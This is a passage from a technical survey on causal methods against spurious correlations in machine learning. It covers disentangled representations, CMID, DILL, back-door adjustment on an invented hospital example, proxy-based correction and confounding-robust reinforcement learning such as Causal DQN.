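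For images, Zhou and colleagues first train an ordinary network and apply the same calculation to the features in its last hidden layer. They use the median range as an estimate of diversity. In their three image datasets, the median was between 0.12 and 0.22 in the settings where invariant risk minimisation did worse and between 0.38 and 0.45 where it did better. Six settings are too few to establish a threshold. The median could also miss a shortcut that affects only a few features, so the largest ranges are also worth checking.

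A large range in a feature's correlation with Y across environments doesn't prove that the feature is spurious. In the linear example with fixed noise, raising the variance of X₁ from 1 to 9 raises its correlation with Y from 0.71 to 0.95, while the correlation for X₂ rises only from 0.82 to 0.95. The check would therefore wrongly make X₁, the cause, look less stable than X₂, its by-product. Regression weights are a useful second check, because the weight stays at 1 when Y is regressed on X₁ alone.

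Engineers should also compare the number of environments with the number of nuisance variables that could change independently. Two cities may be enough if daylight is the only suspected nuisance variable, but probably not if the camera, weather and road markings differ as well. If the ranges are small or the environments too few, data from a new kind of place will usually help more than more data from the same places.

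## Separating correlated factors inside the representation

The methods for several environments work best with a short list of meaningful variables, but a camera supplies only pixels. Daylight affects almost every pixel in a frame, and no single pixel stands for traffic, so an engineer cannot remove daylight by deleting particular pixels. A network must first turn the image into a short list of numbers, called features, which together form a representation. In a disentangled representation, separate features carry separate factors of the scene.

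### Why unlabelled images are not enough

The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a few features and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the features to be statistically independent, in the hope that independent features will match the real factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence cannot ensure this, because two or more independent factors can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution.

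A simple case shows why. Suppose that brightness b and traffic density t are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (b + t)/√2 and v = (b − t)/√2.

The variables u and v also have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent. A decoder can compute b and t from u and v and draw exactly the same images, so no number of images can show whether the features should be b and t or u and v. The difference matters when a policy should ignore brightness, because brightness affects both u and v, and dropping either one would also lose information about traffic.

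Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the independence penalty mattered more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels, and no evidence that disentangled representations helped networks learn later tasks from fewer examples.

The theorem applies when a learner has only unlabelled images and no assumptions about how they arose. Researchers therefore add information of four kinds:

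- **Time order.** Only a few factors usually change between successive frames of a video.
- **Paired images.** Two images that share most of their factors help to isolate the ones that differ.
- **Interventions.** If someone changes one factor at a time, the resulting change in the images belongs to that factor and its effects.
- **Labels.** Even a small number of images with known factors can show which features to separate.

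### Why independence merges correlated factors

A penalty for dependence does further harm when the factors are correlated in training, as a causal variable and its shortcut always are. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses foot length and body height as its example. If both are scaled to have variance 1, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. If the data are also normally distributed, the sum and difference are independent. A network trained to produce independent features will therefore tend to learn "overall size" and "foot length relative to height", each of which mixes the two factors.

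Separate features for foot length and height would make the network worse at the task it is trained on, because a decoder that treats them as independent produces tall people with small feet far too often. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model with independent features can match correlated data perfectly only if its features are entangled.

In a study of 4,260 networks, researchers scored how hard it was to separate pairs of factors. In images of simple three-dimensional objects, the score for object size and viewing angle was 0.08 when the two were uncorrelated. It rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as they strengthened the correlation, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller in two other datasets.

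A little extra information removed much of the entanglement. Using 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues corrected the two entangled features after training and reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in just one factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs followed the correlation. Träuble and colleagues suggest that neighbouring frames from a video of a moving robot arm could provide such pairs.

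Labels do not help if training still demands independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that this fails even when every factor has a label. The reason follows from a basic fact about mutual information, I. If feature z₁ fully determines factor a₁ and feature z₂ fully determines factor a₂, then

I(z₁; z₂) ≥ I(a₁; a₂).

In the driving example, daylight and traffic share about 0.71 bits of information. If one feature fully encodes daylight and another fully encodes traffic, the two features must share at least that much, so a penalty that forces their shared information to zero destroys information about daylight, traffic or both.

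The paper recommends conditional independence instead, I(z₁; z₂ | a₁) = 0. Once the true traffic level is known, the traffic feature should contain no further information about the daylight feature. This allows traffic and daylight to be correlated overall but rules out a traffic feature that varies with the light when the traffic level is fixed.

The labels must be detailed enough for this to work. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) proves that conditioning on labels can still destroy useful information if correlations remain within a label. For example, the label "heavy traffic" might cover both queues of lorries, mostly at night, and queues of cars, mostly by day. Brightness would then still correlate with the kind of traffic, so a feature forced to contain no information about brightness would lose some information about the kind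 of traffic.

### CMID: using the past instead of labels

A reinforcement learning agent rarely has labels for the factors in its images, but it has a record of what it saw and did. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use that record in place of labels. Their method, CMID, adds a training task to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm.

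It starts from a causal graph over time. At step t, the state variables s¹ₜ and s²ₜ each cause one feature, z¹ₜ and z²ₜ. The policy uses both features to choose an action aₜ, and the action affects both state variables at the next step. The previous action is therefore a common cause of the two present features:

z¹ₜ ← s¹ₜ ← aₜ₋₁ → s²ₜ → z²ₜ.

This is a back-door path, which makes the two features correlate although neither affects the other. Comparing only moments with the same previous action (conditioning on that action) blocks the path.

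But conditioning on the action alone opens another path. The action is also an effect of both earlier features, and learning an effect can link its causes. Suppose a car brakes either because traffic is heavy or because the road is dark. If it has just braked on a bright road, traffic must be heavy, even if light and traffic are otherwise unrelated. A variable with two causes on a path is called a collider, and here conditioning on it opens the route

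z¹ₜ ← s¹ₜ ← s¹ₜ₋₁ → z¹ₜ₋₁ → aₜ₋₁ ← z²ₜ₋₁ ← s²ₜ₋₁ → s²ₜ → z²ₜ.

Conditioning on the earlier feature z¹ₜ₋₁ as well blocks this route. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so the complete condition includes the whole history of actions and of one of the features:

z¹ₜ is independent of z²ₜ, given z¹₀, …, z¹ₜ₋₁ and a₀, …, aₜ₋₁.

Dunion and colleagues use only the previous step because the full history would make the task very hard to learn. In their tests, adding one or two more steps slowed training. They also encode each frame separately. Agents usually receive several frames at once so that they can judge speed, but speed causes changes in position, which would add links that the graph leaves out.

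Each training update works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current frame into 56 features. For each feature n, the method records a condition c, which consists of that feature's previous value and the previous action.
2. The method finds the five moments in the batch with the most similar conditions. It keeps feature n from the current moment but takes all the other features from one of those similar moments. This shuffled sample shows what the features would look like if n were independent of the rest, given c.
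3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real samples from shuffled ones. If D is its estimate of the probability that a sample is shuffled, training minimises the average over all features of log D(real) + log(1 − D(shuffled)).
4. The encoder learns to make real samples look shuffled, by minimising α times the average of log(1 − D(real)). The constant α sets the weight of this task relative to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which also trains the encoder.

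If the best possible discriminator performs no better than chance, the real and shuffled samples have the same distribution, so the features are conditionally independent.

This condition can't detect when a feature mixes two properties that stay fixed throughout an episode. The feature then stays fixed too, so its previous value determines its present one, and the condition holds despite the mixing. Colour and body shape are both fixed in the tests below, so the graph alone doesn't explain why CMID separates them. The reward presumably helps, because the two body shapes need different actions whatever their colour.

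### How much CMID helped

Dunion and colleagues tested CMID on four simulated control tasks, each with two versions of the body the agent controls. The versions differed in details such as the length of a pole, so each needed its own policy. In training, version A was blue 95% of the time and green otherwise, and version B was the reverse. They then swapped the colours or made colour unrelated to the body, and measured the agents' total reward before any further training.

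"Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning" adds CMID to SVEA, an algorithm that trains agents on altered images to make them more robust. It also compares CMID with TED, an earlier disentanglement method that assumes the factors are independent.

| Task | Colours swapped: SVEA | Colours swapped: TED | Colours swapped: CMID | Colours unrelated: SVEA | Colours unrelated: CMID |
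|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 233 | 577 | 746 | 372 | 879 |
| Walking | 461 | 543 | 794 | 652 | 815 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 634 | 755 | 940 | 680 | 953 |
| Standing on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 | 527 | 816 |

CMID improved on SVEA in all eight comparisons, by 77% on average. The cart task raises this average considerably, with gains of 220% and 137%; the other three tasks average about 43%. Each figure comes from five random seeds, and some are uncertain. For example, on the one-legged task with swapped colours, the standard error for SVEA was 171, larger than the gain of 140.

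Further tests on the cart task support the explanation. A version of CMID without the condition, which simply pushed the features towards independence, did worse in training and after the swap. When Dunion and colleagues tested the trained agents on 216 new colours, average reward was 692 with CMID and 220 without it. CMID also worked under stronger correlations than SVEA, although its performance fell when colour matched the body 99% of the time.

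CMID increased the running time by 67% on average. It is a reasonable choice for an agent that learns from images in a simulator, if the suspected shortcut is a simple visual property and at least a few training episodes break the correlation. Dunion and colleagues did not test moving backgrounds or camera angles. CMID may also need a longer history to handle correlations that extend over many steps.

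### DILL: altering the scene and predicting the task

For robots that follow written instructions, engineers can create the missing information by editing recordings. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* presents one such method, DILL. It uses one encoder for the task and another for the domain (viewpoint, lighting, background and camera quality).

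The researchers took about 158,000 recordings from simulators and real robots and altered short clips from them, for example by changing the viewpoint, replacing the background or adding sensor noise. They used these clips to make two kinds of pair:

- The task encoder trains on pairs that show the same clip under two different alterations.
- The domain encoder trains on pairs that show different clips under the same alteration.

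Both encoders learn to give the two members of a pair similar codes. For a clip with code z whose partner has code z⁺, the loss is

−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ⁺)/τ)],

where sim measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the partners of all the clips in the batch. The loss is low when a clip's code is closer to its own partner than to the others. The batch includes other moments from the same recording, so the task encoder has to represent what is happening in the clip and can't succeed just by recognising the task.

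A further penalty discourages overlap between the two codes by pushing their joint distribution towards an uncorrelated normal distribution. Independence is a more reasonable goal here than in Träuble and colleagues' example because the software can apply any alteration to any clip, which weakens the original link between task and appearance.

The robot's policy then learns to use the current image and instruction to predict the task code of the next few moments and to form a description of the present scene that should not overlap with the domain code. It uses both the prediction and the description to choose its actions. The two encoders are needed only in training, so the trained robot is almost as fast as one without DILL.

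The first test of DILL was a version of the swapped-viewpoint test designed by Xing and colleagues. An ordinary policy never completed the instructed task and did the task associated with the viewpoint 73% of the time. With DILL, the policy completed the instructed task 58% of the time and took the viewpoint shortcut 5% of the time. A policy that predicted codes from an ordinary video encoder still never completed the instructed task and took the shortcut 65% of the time, so predicting the future was not enough by itself.

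They then used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the conditions of familiar simulated tasks. The table compares DILL with OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest existing policy they tested.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | DILL |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 10.4% | 68.4% |
| Sensor noise | 49.9% | 68.7% |
| Lighting | 76.8% | 69.4% |
| Background | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| **Average of these four** | 57.7% | 69.1% |
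| **Average of all seven kinds of change** | 55.8% | 50.8% |

DILL's lead of 11.4 points on visual changes thus comes from camera position and noise. Both resemble alterations used to train its encoders, although the researchers used no images from the benchmark. The extra data alone doesn't explain the result, since a policy with the same architecture, trained on the same altered recordings but without the encoders, averaged only 38.2%.

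The seven-way average also includes changes to the instructions, the robot's starting position and the layout of objects. DILL did worse than OpenVLA-OFT on all three, and it succeeded in 2.9% of trials when the instructions changed. DILL therefore reduces reliance on visual shortcuts but does not improve robustness in general.

On a real robot arm, the researchers trained policies on red targets seen from the left and blue targets seen from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. An ordinary policy succeeded 29.7% of the time, while one trained with DILL succeeded 80.2% of the time and no longer took the shortcut. A simpler version, which used the task code of the present moment instead of the future, did about as well, at 83.3%. Engineers who only want to remove a known visual shortcut could try that version first.

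### Tests of causal representation learning

DILL separates two broad groups of factors. Causal representation learning more ambitiously tries to recover the individual factors behind an image and, often, the graph of which causes which. Theorems show that this is possible under various assumptions, but researchers have mostly tested the methods on synthetic data that satisfy those assumptions. Real datasets rarely include a record of their true factors, so *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) still relies on simulated images.

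In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a physical tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters between them. They controlled the five true factors that determine each image: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A network trained with labels could recover all five from the images, so the images contained enough information to identify them.

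They chose one method from each of three families, and none consistently recovered the factors:

- **Interventions.** The first method received 10,000 images from the ordinary system and 10,000 from each of five versions in which the researchers had shifted one setting. The average correlation between the true factors and the matching features was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. On images from a simulator of the same tunnel, it was 0.89.
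- **Several views.** The next method compared the camera images with other sensor readings to find the factors they shared. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though one of the sensors measured each angle almost directly.
- **Time order.** The last method received sequences of images, with a record of which setting the researchers had changed at each step. Its features explained only 9% of the variation in the factors they were supposed to match, and only 12% in the simulator.

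The first method's failure probably comes from noise. The simulator always produces the same image from the same settings, whereas the real light flickers and the camera adds errors. The other two methods did about as badly on simulated data as on real data, so noise cannot be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues checked their software by reproducing experiments from the original papers, but they could not determine whether the cause was the networks, the training procedure or the amount of data.

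The experiment tested three methods on one device, which is too little evidence to judge whether the whole approach works. The researchers also chose how the five settings influenced one another, so the experiment did not test assumptions about causal structure in nature. But the tunnel is much simpler than a street or a kitchen, so a method that fails on the tunnel is unlikely to be reliable in either of those places.

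Tests in realistic simulations gave similar results. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated scenes of physical processes, robots and traffic with known factors. On images of three physical processes, a network trained with labels had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true factors, while the best of four methods trained without labels reached 0.58. On a video scene of a robot, five methods scored between 0.19 and 0.25.

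Part of the gap arises because three of the four image methods captured most of the information about the factors without separating it. By another measure, their features together explained 84% to 97% of the variation in the factors, but an engineer who wants to drop one factor and keep the rest needs them separated.

Chen and colleagues did not adjust these scenes to suit the methods. For example, the best image method needs 2n + 1 distinct environments to separate n factors that vary between them, but the data had only four. The method's score clearly improved when they generated enough environments. Wrong environment labels did more harm than too few environments.

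These results are a reason to use labels wherever engineers can get them. If they already suspect that daylight or camera position is a confounder, labelling some images for that factor is likely to be cheaper and more reliable than trying to discover every factor in the scene. Before relying on any representation, they can change one factor in a simulator and check that only the features meant to represent it change.

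### A separate factor may still be a shortcut

Disentanglement makes it possible for a policy to ignore a factor, but even a perfect separation would not reveal which factors to ignore. The car in the daylight example had daylight and the traffic sensor as two separate inputs from the start, and the best rule in training still relied on daylight.

In the CMID experiments, the reward gave the agent a reason not to rely on colour. An agent that judged its body by colour chose the wrong policy in 5% of episodes and lost reward. If colour had matched the body in every episode, relying on it would not have reduced reward, and a disentangled agent could have used colour as readily as an entangled one.

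With DILL, people decided what counted as a nuisance when they listed the alterations that should not affect the task. The researchers acknowledge that a background can be a misleading cue in one setting and part of the task in another. Similarly, daylight is a nuisance variable when a car judges traffic but a causal variable when it decides whether to turn on the headlights. Images alone cannot show which role a factor has, because that depends on the task.

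Engineers can find out whether the right action depends on a factor by running trials with a feature hidden, as in the mask search for imitation learning, or by changing the factor and checking whether the right action changes too. Without these tests, someone who understands the task has to decide. The same is true when engineers split a reward model's score into separate qualities.

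## Correcting for a confounder that is recorded, seen through proxies, or never seen

Hiding a nuisance variable from a policy does not help if a confounder has distorted the log of what each action achieved, as in the earlier example of doctors who treat their gravest patients most aggressively. Correcting the log requires some knowledge of the confounder. The correction is simple if someone recorded the confounder, harder if they recorded only proxies for it, and partial at best if nobody observed it.

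### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

In this invented log of 1,000 patients, half are gravely ill. The table shows how many recovered out of those who received each treatment.

| Condition | Aggressive treatment | Ordinary treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| **All patients** | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

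Aggressive treatment did better than ordinary treatment among both the grave patients and the mild ones. Its total is 12 points lower only because 80% of the patients who received it were gravely ill.

Back-door adjustment gives both treatments the same mix of patients. With x for the treatment, y for recovery and z for the patient's condition,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

This gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70% for aggressive treatment and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% for ordinary treatment. The adjusted comparison favours aggressive treatment by 15 percentage points.

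*Towards Robust Trajectory Representations* (2024) derives the formula in three steps, and the hospital example shows where each could go wrong:

1. Split the effect by condition: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).
2. Replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z), because the choice of treatment does not change how ill the patient already was. This step fails if z is a consequence of the treatment, such as a later transfer to intensive care.
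3. Replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z), because among equally ill patients the doctor's choice reveals nothing more about the likely outcome. This step fails if the doctors also considered something else that affects recovery, such as age.

The log must also contain both treatments at every level of the confounder. If the doctors had treated every grave patient aggressively, nobody could tell from the log how such patients fare without aggressive treatment. The average across conditions matters only when the policy must act without knowing the patient's condition. Otherwise, it can compare the treatments among patients with the same condition.

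### Training for the worst group

Back-door adjustment weights each level of the confounder by its share of the log. If those shares will change in deployment and nobody knows how, engineers can instead train for the group on which the policy does worst. With R_g(θ) for the average loss in group g of a network with weights θ, worst-group training looks for

min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ).

In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses after each batch, and minimises the weighted total loss. In the daylight example, this objective favours the sensor rule, which has no worst-group gap.

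Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective achieves little by itself in large networks, because these networks already fit even the worst groups almost perfectly in training, leaving hardly any worst-group loss to reduce. The method worked once the researchers also penalized large weights strongly or ended training early, which kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 points, and average accuracy stayed high.

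Worst-group training needs a group label for every training example, and it cannot help a group that has no examples. It can also concentrate on the wrong group. If a group does badly because many of its labels are wrong, it will keep raising that group's weight even though the network can learn nothing useful from the errors.

### Scene types in motion forecasting

Forecasting models use the past paths of cars and pedestrians to predict their future paths. If most cars in the training data accelerated through pedestrian crossings, a model might predict acceleration for a car that is about to stop at one. To correct for this kind of error, researchers apply the back-door formula with the past path as x, the future path as y and the type of scene as z.

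Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patterns*, treat the road layout as the confounder. Their prediction is an average over n layouts,

Σᵢ g(past path, layout sᵢ, other road users) × 1/n,

where g is the forecasting network. A diffusion model generates the layouts from random noise. The method then makes a second prediction with zeros in place of the car's past path and subtracts it from the first, to reduce the bias that comes from the other road users.

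On nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, the best of the model's five guesses was off by 1.17 metres on average, compared with 1.18 metres for the closest competitor, NEST. The model's advantage was much clearer with heavy noise in the input, where its error was 1.40 metres and NEST's was 1.59. Removing the causal parts of the model raised its error on clean data to 1.59 metres. But this test removed the adjustment and the subtraction together and also simplified the network's final stage, so the adjustment's own contribution is unknown. Weighting the layouts equally is a further assumption, because Wang and colleagues do not estimate how common each one is.

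A more basic objection to using the formula for forecasting is that a forecaster only observes the past path, whereas a doctor sets the treatment. As long as the link between scene and path stays the same, the path is useful evidence about the scene, so P(y | x) gives better predictions than P(y | do(x)). If the scene is also available to the model, predicting from both is better still. Averaging over scenes with fixed weights discards the path's evidence about the scene, so it should help only where the link changes, such as in a city with different roads.

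Many datasets don't label the scene type that matters, so researchers construct a substitute. Ge, Song and Huang (2023), in *Causal Intervention for Human Trajectory Prediction with Cross Attention Mechanism*, treat the social environment as the confounder and represent it with an attention module. The module improved three existing models on pedestrian data. The survey by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, describes other substitutes. Some methods learn a probability distribution for the confounder and sample from it. Another method treats features the network pays little attention to as non-causal, then trains the network to make the same prediction when those features vary.

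Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, build their substitute by clustering. They start from VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes show straight driving, which could teach a planner to go straight by default. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, it could also learn to slow down at empty ones. The method has three steps:

1. Run a trained copy of VAD on every training scene and collect its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and moving road users.
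2. Cluster these descriptions into 10, 3 and 6 typical patterns respectively.
3. Train a new network with added modules. Some adjust how it classifies objects and map elements, while others estimate how much of a description the patterns can predict and subtract a learned share of that part.

This procedure only approximates the back-door formula. The average planning error fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, and the error on turns fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. A test of reliance on the car's own speed is less convincing, because setting the speed reading to zero raised the error to 6.94 metres for the original network and 4.80 metres for the new one, about nine times the usual error in both cases. In a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next, the success rate rose from 14% to 19%, while the best method in the comparison reached 49%.

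*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) criticises CausalVAD, *Beyond Patterns* and similar methods for choosing confounders from learned features or preset attributes without an outside test of which features are causal. This objection is serious for clustering, because a cluster of junction scenes might reflect a bias in the data but might also contain information about right of way, which the planner needs.

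### Inferring the confounder from proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded one. Suppose the hospital did not record how ill its patients were, but a nurse flagged those who looked gravely ill. The flag is right 80% of the time, whatever the treatment or outcome. The same 1,000 patients would then produce this table:

| Nurse's flag | Aggressive treatment | Ordinary treatment |
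|---|---|---|
| Grave | 178 of 340 (52%) | 88 of 160 (55%) |
| Mild | 112 of 160 (70%) | 262 of 340 (77%) |

Adjusting for the flag as if it were the true condition gives 61% for aggressive treatment and 66% for ordinary treatment. This reduces the bias, but the comparison still favours the wrong treatment.

An analyst who knows how often the flag is wrong can do better. Let g and m be the numbers of grave and mild patients who received aggressive treatment. Then

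0.8g + 0.2m = 340 and 0.2g + 0.8m = 160,

so g = 400 and m = 100, as in the original log. The same equations for the patients who recovered give 200 and 90. Repeating the calculation for ordinary treatment restores the rest of the original table, and back-door adjustment then works as before.

A weak proxy makes this calculation unreliable. If the flag is right with probability q, solving the equations requires dividing by 2q − 1, which magnifies any random error in the counts. The divisor is 0.6 when the flag is right 80% of the time, but 0.1 when it is right 55% of the time.

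Analysts often don't know a proxy's error rate. Proximal causal inference doesn't require it, but needs two proxies. One must have no link with the outcome except through the treatment and the hidden condition. The other must have no link with the treatment or the first proxy except through the hidden condition. Both must also vary enough with the hidden condition to distinguish its levels. The method therefore relies on assumptions about the causal graph that may be impossible to confirm from the data alone.

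### A learned causal graph as the proxy

*DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of the environment's dynamics as a proxy for the confounder. Its agents receive a goal g as well as the state s. A hidden property z, such as an object's shape, can affect both, which opens the path s ← z → g → a from the state to the action a. An agent that has only lifted cubes may therefore fail to lift a sphere.

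The agent can't observe z or sample the goals it will meet in deployment, so it can't adjust for either. DSAP adjusts for a learned causal graph G instead:

P(s̃ | do(s)) = Σ_G P(s̃ | s, G) P(G),

where s̃ is a simplified state that leaves out irrelevant variables. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a matrix of links that predicts each variable of the next state from the present state and action. Penalties keep the number of links small and rule out cycles. The remaining links form G.
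2. Combine the state with each of several sampled graphs, and average the results to obtain s̃.
3. Give s̃, G and the goal to the policy, and average its actions over several samples.

The table shows success rates on three robot tasks after the environment changed. In the lifting task, a sphere replaced the cube. The wiping task had a table with more friction, and the stacking task had blocks of new shapes and colours and an immovable distractor. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions.

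| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| Best of six other methods | 90.1% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP without simplified states | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

Results varied widely across the ten random seeds, and only the lead on wiping is clearly larger than chance would explain. DSAP scored best on two of three further tasks and second on the third.

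Wang and colleagues prove that the data determine a unique graph if the agent observes every state variable and the statistical dependencies in the data exactly match the links in the graph. They also assume that the state divides into separate variables, and they call this assumption the method's key limitation.

The proof concerns the graph, not the hidden property the graph is supposed to represent. A cube and a sphere could easily have the same graph, since the gripper moves both, and the graph would then contain no information about shape. In that case, DSAP's success might come mainly from dropping irrelevant variables. The large losses without simplified states are consistent with this explanation, but the wrong graph also hurt performance, so the graph's content matters too.

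### Bounds when the confounder left no trace

If the hospital's log contains neither the patients' condition nor any proxy for it, no amount of logged data can determine how well each treatment works. Half of the patients received aggressive treatment, and 58% of that half recovered. Under aggressive treatment, the other half might all have recovered, or none of them might have, and the log would be the same in both cases.

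The log still limits the possible answers. The value of action x is an average over the cases where the decision-maker chose x and the cases where they did not:

E[Y | do(x)] = P(x) E[Y | x] + P(not x) E[Y if x | not x].

The log provides everything except the last factor, which is the reward that x would have earned in cases where the decision-maker chose something else. If rewards always lie between a and b, so does this factor. Therefore

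P(x) E[Y | x] + P(not x) a ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) E[Y | x] + P(not x) b.

The recovery rate for aggressive treatment lies between 29% (0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 0%) and 79% (0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 100%). For ordinary treatment, it lies between 35% and 85%. The true values, 70% and 55%, are inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which treatment is better.

The width of each range is P(not x) × (b − a). More data makes the estimates of its endpoints more precise but does not narrow the range. The range is narrow only for actions the decision-maker almost always took.

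A cautious learner can choose the action with the highest lower bound. This limits how badly its policy can do, but it may not identify the best action. In this example, the learner would choose ordinary treatment, which has a recovery rate of at least 35%, although aggressive treatment is 15 points better.

### Causal DQN: learning from worst-case values

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the lower bound to sequences of decisions. Their learner watches a demonstrator that sees more than it does, the same difficulty that can defeat an imitator, but here the log includes rewards. The worst-case value Q of action x in state s satisfies

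Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [R(s, x) + γ E(max over x′ of Q(s′, x′))] + P(not x | s) × [a + γ min over s′ of max over x′ of Q(s′, x′)].

R(s, x) is the average recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation is over the recorded transitions. If only one decision remains, the terms with γ disappear, leaving the simple lower bound. When more decisions remain, the equation also assumes that an action the demonstrator did not take would have led to the worst possible next state.

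Causal DQN trains a network to satisfy this equation. Whereas an ordinary deep Q-network updates its estimate for one action after each recorded decision, Causal DQN updates its estimates for all of them:

- For the action that the demonstrator took, the target is the usual one: the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
- For every other action, the target is the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst state in a random sample.

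The learner therefore gives a high value only to actions that the demonstrator chose often and that went well.

Li and colleagues tested this on Atari games in which the demonstrator saw the whole screen but the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, for example, they hid the opponent's paddle and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck near a corner, so centre shots look better to the learner than they are. Causal DQN learned to play the ball into the corners, where the opponent could not return it.

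The table compares Causal DQN with two ordinary deep Q-networks, one that learned from the same demonstrations and one that practised by itself on the partly hidden screen. All three trained for 1 million steps.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own practice | DQN, demonstrations | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
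| Breakout | 219 | 2 | 1 | 131 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
| RoadRunner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

Causal DQN averaged 1.04 times the demonstrator's score, compared with 0.13 times for the DQN that practised by itself and 0.10 times for the one that learned from demonstrations. It beat the demonstrator in seven games. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator may itself have relied on misleading parts of the screen.

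These are large differences, but the experiment favoured the method. Li and colleagues chose to hide areas that the demonstrator used but a good player does not need, so a strong policy was still available to the learner. The demonstrator also kept playing throughout training, whereas a hospital's log is fixed. The DQN that practised by itself usually began to improve after about 3 million steps, so its low scores partly reflect short training. The twelve-game comparison included only versions of DQN. Since the worst-case targets favour the demonstrator's usual actions, a comparison with plain imitation would help show how much of the gain comes from staying close to the demonstrator.

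### Using an upper bound to guide practice

An agent that can practise after studying the log can use best-case estimates instead of relying on the worst case. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) calculate an upper bound on the value of each state and use it to guide exploration. Their equation resembles the one for Causal DQN, but it assumes the highest reward and the best next state for actions not taken.

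The upper bound φ(s) then changes the reward y that the agent receives during practice:

shaped reward = y + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state and a penalty for moving to a less promising one. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses and penalties add up to −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

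The best policy stays the same whatever φ is, which matters because the method only approximates the upper bound. Robots choose from a continuous range of actions, where the probability of any exact action is zero, so Juliani and colleagues use a probability density instead. They also replace the best state anywhere with the best one nearby. These approximations could produce values that are not true upper bounds, but a poor φ can only slow learning or misdirect exploration.

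The tests covered six simulated robot tasks in 18 settings, each with different sensor readings removed. The recorded data came from agents with all the sensors, but the new agent had to practise without the missing readings, using the SAC learning algorithm.

The table shows scores relative to SAC without shaping. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

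| Method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping from a standard offline method (CQL) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Shaping from a learned reward (T-REX) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SAC with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Shaping from the causal upper bound | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

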